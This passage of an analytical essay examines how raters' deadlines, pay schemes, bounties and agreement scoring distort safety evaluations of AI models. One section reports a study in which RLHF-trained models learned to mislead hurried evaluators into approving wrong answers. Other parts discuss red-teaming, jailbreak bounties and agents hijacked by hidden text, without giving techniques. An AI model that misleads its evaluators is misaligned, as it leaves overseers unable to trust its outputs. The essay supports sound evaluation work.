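Whether the rule makes the results worse depends on what used to happen to skipped tasks. Take the earlier example of 10,000 answers with 200 failures, and suppose that 1,000 of the answers concern medicine and contain 100 of the failures. Skipping these is clearly better if a doctor then labels them. If nobody does, the lab has only 9,000 labeled answers containing 100 failures, a failure rate of 1.1% instead of 2%. Raters without medical training might catch only one in five of the medical failures, but the lab would otherwise miss those 20 failures.

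Even when nobody takes over a skipped task, the lab can see that 1,000 answers have no label and that it has not tested the model on medicine. If raters are not allowed to skip, the 80 medical failures they miss are marked as acceptable. The notes can prevent this if the lab uses them to set those labels aside or send the answers to an expert. If the lab averages the scores and ignores the notes, it will think it has tested medicine when it has not. Google's public reply did not explain what happens to the notes.

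The rule also means that a rater who runs out of time on an unfamiliar subject can no longer skip the task and must exceed the time limit or guess.

### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems are working. It said that raters comment on style and format as well as content, and that under the rule, they were asked to rate only what they understood. In 2025, it similarly told the Guardian that the ratings were "one of many aggregated data points."

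Google's point about format is fair, since a rater who knows no cardiology can still say whether an answer is badly organized. Its point about direct influence answers the worry that a rater who wrongly approves a drug dose teaches Gemini to recommend it. But Google also confirms that it uses the ratings for measurement, which is the purpose of a safety evaluation. If raters miss failures, the company may see no need to fix them.

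Combining ratings reduces errors that differ from one rater to the next. If some raters are too strict and others too lenient, their average may be about right. But a short deadline can lead many raters to make the same mistakes. The raters in the earlier example would report a failure rate of about 1.7% instead of 2% whether Google collected ten thousand ratings or ten million. GlobalLogic has several raters judge the same case and settle their differences in consensus meetings, but people on the same timer are likely to overlook many of the same problems.

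Google could argue that biased ratings still show whether a model is improving. If raters missed the same share of failures and wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable responses in every version, a fall in the true failure rate from 2% to 1% could appear as a fall from 1.7% to 1.1%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a case in which the errors did not stay constant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The lab then trains the first model to earn high scores from the reward model. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without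 knowing which were which, and the researchers knew the correct answers. For the programs, the researchers replaced the reward model with two simple tests like those the evaluators tended to write.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
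| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, yet the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A lab that relied on these evaluators would have overestimated how much the models had improved. The evaluators were making an effort. They earned twice as much for a correct judgment on the reading task as for a wrong one, and used the full three minutes.

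The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so it is unclear how many of the errors the deadline caused. The models were also small by current standards, and the evaluators were looking for wrong answers rather than safety violations. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that hurried raters are equally reliable on every version of a model. It also illustrates how ratings can influence a model indirectly, through a reward model. Google's reply does not rule out this kind of influence.

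### The union survey

The accounts from Google's raters come from a few people. Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected 160 survey responses and 15 interviews, which cover a wider range of jobs and companies. The two organizations first tested the survey on members of the Alphabet Workers Union.

AETs applied to 69% of respondents, and more than half of them, over a third of the whole sample, said the AETs were often too short for them to complete the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or escalated them (passed them to someone else) at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If these figures are close to typical, labs need to know what happens to skipped and escalated tasks.

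Workers also had reason to worry about how a vendor would treat a slow or skipped task. Only 14% said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Some 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those people were not paid during that time.

The survey's headline figure of 87% for inadequate training appears to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never," which makes the problem sound more frequent than it was. In the breakdown, 20% said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. Just under half had the problem every week, which is still a lot. Poor training also makes a given AET harder to meet, because an unprepared rater has to look up things that a trained one would know.

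People with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey, and the union campaigns for changes that the findings support. The respondents included writers and data collectors as well as people who test models. Most importantly, AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers whether they had enough time to be accurate but did not measure their accuracy. Some workers may do good work in less time than they would like, and others may not realize how much they miss. The survey is good evidence that many data workers have deadlines they consider too short, but it cannot show how many failures go unreported as a result.

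### Time pressure and missed errors

Experiments can measure those errors, though so far they have done so on tasks other than safety rating. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues had 760 Americans judge 32 news headlines, half of them false. About half the participants had no time limit. The others had six seconds per headline and lost their bonus on any they answered late, much as a rater may lose pay for running over. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The difference is small, but so was the time pressure, since people in an untimed pilot took a median of 6.9 seconds.

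The participants in a hurry got worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They accepted more false headlines and rejected more true ones, but did not become more inclined overall to call a headline true. In safety rating, this would mean more missed failures and more false alarms.

False news written by AI produced a different pattern. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news items to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. Some items were genuine or paraphrased, and others contained falsehoods inserted by GPT-4. At random, participants had only seven seconds to read an item, but unlimited time to judge it. Under the time limit, they rated false items 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The limit had no significant effect on ratings of true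 items, and the difference between ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter.

If hurried raters behave like the participants in Sultan and colleagues' study, the reported failure rate may stay the same while individual reports become less reliable. If they behave like those in Shevchenko and colleagues' study, the reported rate will fall and the model will seem safer than it is. The experiments used texts that take seconds to read, so they don't show which outcome is more likely when a rater has ten minutes to judge a 500-word answer.

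Some time limits do very little harm. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) asked 30 workers to identify dog breeds in photographs that disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96%, respectively. When the researchers combined the answers of three workers and kept only the images with enough agreement, accuracy was above 99% under every limit. The researchers favor time limits partly because a flat fee based on an average time can leave slower workers with less than the intended wage.

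Even with dogs, though, the shortest limit reduced accuracy most on hard cases. Workers who had 0.1 seconds correctly identified 69% of the dogs that were small in the picture, while those who had a full second identified 95%. At the shortest limit, three workers also agreed sufficiently on only 161 of the 250 images, so someone would have had to review the other 89.

Voting is a poor remedy when most raters miss the problem. If three raters' misses are independent, a majority vote catches 65% of failures when each rater catches 60%, but only 28% when each catches 35%, as the evaluators did on one of the reading tasks after training in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Lim and colleagues warn against tasks that time out without payment. They also note that their kind of limit could keep workers from taking breaks if it were applied to long documents.

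Evidence from real inspections is closer to an hourly rater's situation. US patent examiners must allow an application unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it, and they get less time for each application when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through successive promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more. Promotion may bring other changes, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment. But the examiners were trained staff making decisions that matter, and the effect is in the direction that critics of AETs would predict.

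A rater who has to finish a quota before logging off is in a similar position to a health inspector whose shift is about to end. The Counter reported a study by the Harvard researchers Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, who found that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when an inspection might keep them past the end of their shift. Fatigue could explain much of the decline over the day, but the end-of-shift result suggests that people also report less when reporting uses up their own time.

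### Setting realistic times

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit time. They need to predict costs, and the workers whom Mao and colleagues paid by the minute were inactive for 15% of the time. Some time pressure may even help. Lim and colleagues cite research in which students understood what they read better under mild pressure and worse under severe pressure. The difficulty in setting a limit is finding out how much time a task needs.

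Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes guidelines that DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, adopted with the nonprofit for projects that use data workers. Under these guidelines, research teams should run a small pilot before launching a project, with people similar to those who will do the main work. The pilot tests whether the instructions are clear and how long each part of the task takes, so that the team can set realistic expectations and pay. Reviewers check each project against the guidelines, and a team that wants to depart from them needs a strong justification.

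DeepMind also decided to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud, and banned rejecting large numbers of tasks at once without a reason. A rater on these terms could finish checking a difficult answer without losing pay. However, the rules were for DeepMind's own research teams, and are not evidence of the terms on which Google's product groups hire raters through vendors such as GlobalLogic. Partnership on AI gives no figures on whether the pilots made labels more accurate.

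A pilot that measures only the average time could lead a lab to set the wrong limit for safety rating. If 2% of the answers are failures, the average almost entirely reflects the time raters take to pass clean answers. The lab could instead include more known failures, time them separately, and try several limits to see where the detection rate begins to fall. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein used a range of limits to estimate the minimum time workers needed to produce good data.

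The vendor could then allot time in two stages. In the running example, the rater would have three minutes to read each answer and would get six more paid minutes to document each failure they flagged. A rater who reported every failure would stay on schedule no matter how often the model failed.

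## Pay that depends on finding a failure

Piece rates and time limits both penalize workers for reporting a failure. Some red-teaming contracts instead reward workers for finding failures, through failure-contingent pay, in which some or all of a worker's earnings depend on getting the model to fail.

In the strictest form, a worker earns nothing for a task until the model fails. A milder form is an ordinary wage with a bonus for each failure. A bounty is a standing offer, usually open to people outside the company, to pay for each report the company accepts. In a prize contest, the organizers divide a fixed pot among the best entries. Of these four arrangements, only the wage with bonuses pays people for the hours in which they find nothing.

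In the earlier example, a rater on $1 a task gave up $2 of earnings by documenting a failure instead of passing the answer. A red-teamer on failure-contingent pay earns nothing extra for a clean result, so they have a reason to keep looking and to write up whatever they find. This is an advantage because a lab can't easily see how hard a red-teamer looked. But the lab wants many kinds of serious failures that real users might meet, while it pays for reports that meet the terms of the contract. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers will tend to produce what they are paid for.

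### What the reports leave out

Suppose a red-teamer could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, and a lab offers $30 for each failure. Searching pays as long as

chance of finding a failure in the next hour × $30 ≥ $15

so the red-teamer should stop when the chance falls below 50%. If the lab improves the model until the chance is 5%, it has to offer $300 to keep the same person searching. If it leaves the payment at $30, people will stop testing the model as it gets safer, and some of the fall in reports will come from their leaving.

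A flat payment also favors failures that are easy to find. If a minor failure takes half an hour to find and a serious one takes ten hours, a $30 payment comes to $60 an hour for the minor failure and $3 an hour for the serious one. The lab would have to pay 20 times as much for the serious failure to make it equally attractive. Rewording an attack that has already worked takes even less time, and so does contriving an odd case that meets the definition of a failure but would never come up in ordinary use.

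Suppose ten red-teamers make 210 attempts to get a chatbot to misbehave. In 200 of them the chatbot behaves properly, and nobody files a report because red-teamers aren't paid for clean results. In the other ten it fails, and each red-teamer files one report describing the same flaw.

The lab has paid for ten reports that give it only one thing to fix, and it can't calculate a failure rate because it doesn't know how many attempts the red-teamers made. They succeeded in 4.8% of their attempts, but the same ten reports could have come from 20 attempts (50%) or 2,000 (0.5%). If the next version of the chatbot brings in only five reports, it will seem twice as safe, even if the red-teamers gave up after 50 attempts and their success rate rose to 10%.

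The lab also doesn't learn from the 200 unsuccessful attempts where its safeguards held, so it can't distinguish a subject on which the chatbot withstood 50 attacks from one that nobody tried.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw would end the duplicate payments, but red-teamers would then risk going unpaid for coming second as well as for finding nothing. Unreported attempts are easier to deal with, because software can log every conversation whether or not the red-teamer files a report. The lab could use a full log to calculate a success rate for these ten people, but not to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the flaw, since they aren't trying to find it.

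### Two hours to break a model

A former worker on Outlier, which Scale AI owns, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity for their 2025 survey about a contract that paid only if the worker made a model fail. The job was "adversarial probing", and the worker had two hours for each task. If the model didn't fail, the worker got no pay and, in their words, "just lost two hours". The worker objected that the time a task took on such projects depended on the AI rather than on the person doing it.

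The worker did not say what the fee was, so suppose it was $30. If the model fails after an hour in half of the tasks and lasts two hours without failing in the rest, the worker earns $30 for every three hours of work, or $10 an hour. If the lab then improves the model so that it fails in only one task out of ten, the worker earns $30 for every 19 hours, or $1.58 an hour.

The deadline also encourages false alarms. With ten minutes left, the worker may have only a doubtful answer that a reviewer might accept as a failure. Submitting it could earn $30, and not submitting it earns nothing. This is the opposite of the incentive for a rater with too little time, who has reason to mark an answer "no problem". A worker who decides after two honest hours that the model is robust doesn't get paid, even though that finding is useful to the lab.

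This is one anonymous person's account of one kind of project. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on reporters' interviews with more than 50 contractors at Outlier and its competitors, offers some support for it. Outlier workers who ran over time could abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. Two workers on different continents confirmed that they earned nothing for a task still unfinished after the overtime, although this did not happen on every project. Most of the contractors interviewed were writing prompts or rating answers, so the interviews support the rule about expired tasks but not the specific account of red-teaming.

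One of them, in North Carolina, said that when the timer ran out, all the work on the task "was scrapped." If Outlier did the same with red-teaming tasks, its client might have received the successful attacks but no record of the hours spent on attacks that failed. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

Outlier also quotes hourly rates. One British worker told AlgorithmWatch that he started at $15 an hour. A red-teamer actually paid that rate for every hour would earn $30 for the two hours whether or not the model failed. They could report that it didn't fail, and wouldn't need to pass off a doubtful answer as a failure. They would also have less reason to search hard in the second hour.

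### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

In its early red-teaming project, Anthropic paid crowdworkers for trying to make a model behave badly, whether or not they succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the terms, including who did the work and what they earned, in detail that labs seldom publish, though the models were far weaker than today's.

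The red team had 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, which was California's minimum wage at the time. On Upwork, Anthropic paid $20 an hour.

A worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, talked to a model and, after each turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell workers which one they had.

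Anthropic paid workers the same for unsuccessful conversations as for successful ones, so it collected both. Workers submitted 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. If Anthropic had paid only for successes, and workers had submitted nothing else, it would have lost about 25,000 attempts. With the full record, Ganguli and colleagues could compare success rates across models that differed in size and safety training. They estimated that crowdworkers cost $60,000 or more, which comes to at least $1.50 per attack and $4.40 per success.

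About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. This could have distorted the comparison between models, but the main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers.

Some workers paid by the conversation filled in the same template again and again, with little thought about whether the attack was useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to finish as many tasks as possible. Pay that depended on finding a failure would have removed the reward for templates that never worked and increased it for those that did.

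It's hard to say whether bonuses for finding failures would have improved the search. Workers generally enjoyed the job and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful, so they had some reason to try without a bonus. But Anthropic's staff, testing the same models informally, found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the workers' data. The workers may have lacked the incentive or the knowledge to find them. Anthropic did not compare methods of pay, so its study can't separate these explanations.

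### Who decides that the model failed

Anthropic let the workers rate their own success, which was reasonable when nothing depended on the rating. If the rating determines pay, someone other than the worker has to assign it, and people may disagree about what it should be.

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge each of 1,000 attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On the five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They call this "poor to fair agreement." If Anthropic had paid by success, many payments would have depended on which reviewer got the transcript. In some attacks, workers asked for technical information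 that a reviewer without training in weapons or chemistry could not assess.

Researchers now often use software to decide whether an attack succeeded, but this hasn't settled what counts as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated evaluators to the same model outputs. One of the researchers had labeled 1,040 of these outputs by hand, 48 of them as successful attacks. The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 outputs but disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

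If a contract based payment on the verdict of one of these tools, many payments could be wrong. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 responses, but only 13 of them were among the 48 that the researcher had labeled as successes. Red-teamers would have gone unpaid for the other 35 successes and been paid for 45 responses that the researcher considered acceptable, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. A language model with written criteria came much closer to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81.

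Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, whose labels they treat as a reference point rather than the truth. They also tested two old models with English prompts from one dataset. Even so, a lab that wants to pay for failures has to write down what counts as one. If it pays for any answer that isn't a refusal, it will get many harmless ones. Paying only for answers that could plausibly cause real-world harm requires judges who can recognize them.

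### Humanity's Last Exam

A large project in capability testing, which measures what models can do rather than whether they are safe, also rewarded people for finding questions that models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected from experts. Contributors competed for a share of $500,000, and a question could go forward only if leading models failed to answer it correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions met this requirement and went to human reviewers, who did not have to check a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

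The filter lets through questions that models get wrong, whether because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and no model gave that answer. Those 2,100 questions would all pass and make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. This would happen even if every contributor was honest and careful. Anyone hoping for a prize also had a reason to write trick questions.

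In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with outside experts and its own software. It found that about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

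The organizers responded with their own review. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In a broader review, the disagreement rate was 15.4%. They argue that such rates are normal for tests at this level, since even physicians often disagree about complex health questions.

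Much of the gap between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from how the two groups counted disagreement. The organizers are right that disagreement is not the same as error, but 18% is a lot for an exam whose questions they had asked to have one objectively correct answer. Later work found faults well beyond those subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a systematic check that corrected and re-verified 1,143 questions, though the corrections covered wording and explanations as well as answers.

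This doesn't prove that the contest caused the errors. Proving it would require a comparison with questions that similar experts wrote for a flat fee, without having to defeat a model. But the arithmetic of the filter is reason enough for concern, and it also applies to red-teaming. If a lab pays for whatever its checker marks as a failure, the failures it collects will include the checker's mistakes as well as the model's.

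Scale AI offered a bounty for serious errors in the exam a month after announcing it, before FutureHouse published its audit. Like the original work on the exam, the bounty rewarded people for finding failures. Scale AI said it handled duplicate reports on a first-come, first-served basis.

### Bounties at the labs

Software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, and AI labs have extended the practice to safety. These payments go mainly to independent researchers rather than vendors' workers, but the terms are public, so anyone can see which failures labs will pay for.

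OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary of a press report. OpenAI also runs a private program for biological risks. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled that program's reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that passes its biosafety test, and said it might make smaller awards for partial successes. The figures for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay written before the July increase. By comparison, OpenAI's bounty for conventional security flaws now pays up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

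| Program | What can earn the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | A severe, reproducible problem with a clear remedy | $7,500 |
| Google, AI products | The most serious security failures in its most important products | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, by application or invitation | A new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, private biology program | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
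| OpenAI, conventional security | An exceptional critical flaw | $172,000 |

The public programs leave out much of what raters look for. Google won't pay for outputs that merely violate its content policies, or for false statements. OpenAI also excludes disallowed content in general, on the grounds that ordinary security fixes can't address it. Reporting the chatbot in the first section that gave dangerous advice to people who mentioned self-harm would probably not earn a reward from either company.

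OpenAI also requires a clear way to fix the problem. It told researchers that the goal was "to reward for bug fixes", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The requirement is sensible for a team that has to act on the reports, but it discourages people from reporting failures they can demonstrate without knowing how to fix. Some of the most serious failures may be of this type.

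When hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI also requires that the behavior be reproducible at least half the time. Models vary from one run to the next, so without this kind of rule a researcher could run the same test a thousand times and submit the one bad result. But a 50% threshold is high. If an attack works one time in ten, and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 22 tries has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The essay on bounties makes a similar objection and calls for a much lower threshold. It also quotes program rules under which OpenAI may accept less reliable attacks if their impact is high, so researchers can't be sure whether months of work will qualify.

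When the essay appeared, OpenAI's public program had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also considers that few people may have known about the program, or that OpenAI may have been interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI did not explain which reports it had accepted or rejected. The six rewards are hard to interpret without the total number of reports, because six out of 20 would be a much higher acceptance rate than six out of 2,000. Even that total would leave out people who searched, found nothing and filed no report.

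The essay recommends that labs publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, and make the private programs easier to enter. Both OpenAI's biology program and Anthropic's program require experience and a non-disclosure agreement. Stricter entry saves the lab from sorting through weak reports, but then fewer kinds of people search for failures.

A contest with a fixed prize pool limits the organizer's costs however many failures people find, but each new entrant lowers everyone else's expected earnings. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its red-teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If 1,000 people entered and each spent 40 hours, they would earn an average of $7.50 an hour, and most of them would probably get nothing.

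## Scoring raters by how often they agree

A vendor that wants to reward good rating can't mark most labels right or wrong, because in live work nobody knows the right answer to most tasks. Instead, it can give the same task to several raters and measure how often their labels match. The vendor might use this measure, called inter-rater agreement, to award bonuses, choose whom to retrain or decide who stays on a project.

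Scoring raters by agreement makes some sense, because careful people who apply the same rules to the same text should usually choose the same label, and people who click at random won't. But a rater who notices a failure that the others missed gets the same score as a rater who makes a mistake.

Researchers have measured disagreement on real safety labels, so the evidence here is closer to live safety work than the experiments on pay and deadlines. But none of the studies below randomly assigned raters to a contract that scored their agreement. The only evidence on how such a contract affects failure reports comes from arithmetic, ethnography and workers' testimony.

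### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. Like overall accuracy, it is misleading when failures are rare. Two of the raters from the first section, who each detect 60% of failures and wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable answers, each flag 169 of the 10,000 answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 98.1% of the answers. If one of them is replaced by someone who labels everything "no problem" without reading it, agreement rises to 98.3%, because this person matches the remaining rater on all 9,831 answers that rater passed.

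Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned the same number of failure labels at random. For the two working raters it is 0.0169² + 0.9831² = 0.9668, so kappa is (0.9806 − 0.9668) ÷ (1 − 0.9668), or 0.42. For the rater who reads nothing, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero. Fleiss's kappa, which Ganguli and colleagues used, extends the idea to more than two raters.

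A vendor that uses kappa can therefore catch a rater who passes everything. But kappa doesn't show which rater is right when two disagree, and raters who overlook the same problems will score well.

### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, which calls for training and quality control. The guidelines may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or raters may have different views of what is harmful, in which case someone has to decide how much weight to give each view.

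To find out which was at work, the researchers trained a small model on each rater's labels to represent the rater's apparent policy as readable rules. They then compared these with rules inferred from experts' labels. They applied the method to DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

Some raters were clearly wrong to mark conversations as unsafe because the user was abusive, since the chatbot responded safely and the task was to judge only its response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters tended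 to label this unsafe, perhaps as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less tended to label it safe.

Oesterling and colleagues appear to have included 19 raters whom DICES's creators had excluded for poor work, so carelessness may explain some of the apparent differences in policy. They also acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values overlap, since clarifying a rule requires choosing between values.

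People can also agree on what is harmful but notice different things. A rater who is a nurse may spot a wrong dose that two equally careful raters miss. Labs want several raters partly to catch such errors, but scoring by agreement lowers the nurse's score.

Frequent changes to the guidelines also create disagreement. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian, in the article that Casilli reproduces, that guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently. In April 2025, GlobalLogic told raters that a model could repeat hate speech or sexually explicit material if the user had supplied it. A rater who still followed the old rule would report a failure where a colleague following the new one would not, even if both read carefully. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed.

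### The risk of reporting alone

Suppose a vendor gives each answer to three raters and marks anyone in the minority as wrong. One rater notices a subtle failure, and each of the other two has a 40% chance of noticing it. If the first rater reports the failure, the chance of being marked wrong is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), because both of the others would have to miss it. If the first rater ignores it, the chance is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), because both of the others would have to report it. The rater is therefore more than twice as likely to be marked wrong for reporting a real failure as for ignoring it.

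If each of the others notices the failure with probability p, reporting is the riskier choice whenever

(1 − p)² > p², that is, whenever p < 0.5

So the score favors reporting failures that most raters would catch anyway and discourages reporting those that most would miss.

Whether this threatens a rater's job depends on how often the model fails. If 2% of the answers are failures, all of them this subtle, an honest rater with a 0.5% false alarm rate disagrees with the majority on only about 1% of tasks. Few vendors would dismiss someone for that. But on hard prompts where 30% of the answers are failures, the same rater agrees with the majority 92.5% of the time, while a rater who never reports a failure agrees 95.2% of the time. If the vendor requires 95% agreement, it will remove the honest rater and keep the one who reports nothing.

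Scoring raters by agreement discourages them from inventing failures, since a rater who flags an acceptable answer will nearly always be the only one who does. That could be useful where a contract pays raters a bonus for each failure they report.

### Majority votes

The lab also has to combine the three labels into one. A majority vote catches a failure if at least two raters report it. If each rater notices a failure with probability 0.4, the majority vote catches 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or 35%, of failures. The lab could instead count an answer as a failure if any rater flags it. That rule misses a failure only when all three raters miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of failures.

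The second rule also accepts every rater's false alarms. For 10,000 answers with 200 subtle failures, and raters who each wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable answers, the results are these:

| Rule | Real failures caught | False alarms | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80 (40%) | 49 | 38% |
| Majority of three | 70 (35%) | 1 | 1% |
| Any of three | 157 (78%) | 146 | 48% |

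With a majority vote, the lab pays for three raters and catches fewer failures than it would with one. Adding more raters would lower the catch rate further, to only about 2% of these failures with 101 raters.

Nearly half the reports under the "any rater" rule are wrong, but the lab could have a specialist check them. Checking all 303 reports at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. The raters would need 1,500 hours to read the 10,000 answers three times at three minutes each, so the specialist would add only about 3% to the hours worked.

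This depends on the raters being fairly careful. If each of them wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers, the "any rater" rule would produce about 1,400 false alarms, and the specialist would need about 260 hours. A majority vote would produce 71. Majority voting is therefore much better suited to careless raters and obvious failures than to careful raters and subtle failures. All these figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. If they are not, the lab will gain less from the "any rater" rule.

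### How much people disagree about safety

Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States each label all 350 conversations in the part of DICES that Oesterling and colleagues analyzed. They removed 19 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Trust and safety experts also labeled the conversations.

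The experts disagreed with the majority of the remaining 104 raters on 34% of the conversations. They rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A panel of 104 is too large for this to be an accident of who was on it. The experts wrote rating guidelines as part of their job, so they may have recognized violations that the others didn't know to look for, or they may have been less tolerant. In either case, a rater who sided with the experts on the roughly 105 conversations where they were stricter would have had a poor agreement score.

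Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. The chatbot they used is obsolete, but later studies have also found low agreement.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) uses DIVE, a dataset of images, to show how far disagreement follows age, gender and ethnicity. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. People from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each image, which they saw with the prompt that produced it. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers had deliberately favored images that divided earlier raters, so ordinary outputs would probably cause less disagreement.

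The average differences between groups were small. The chance that a woman found the image more harmful to herself than a man did to himself was 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with White raters it was 57%, and for the youngest raters compared with the oldest it was 50.3%. The differences narrowed when people judged how harmful others would find the image.

However, the choice of raters could change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-person panels, with one panel drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other panel usually passed, out of 450 in the bias category (5% to 6%). A lab that looked only at average scores would not notice this. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that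 the larger group reported. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the backgrounds of the trained raters, so they can't say whether training or experience explains this.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented users with mental health problems. They had detailed scales and a 90-minute session to practice and discuss them. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

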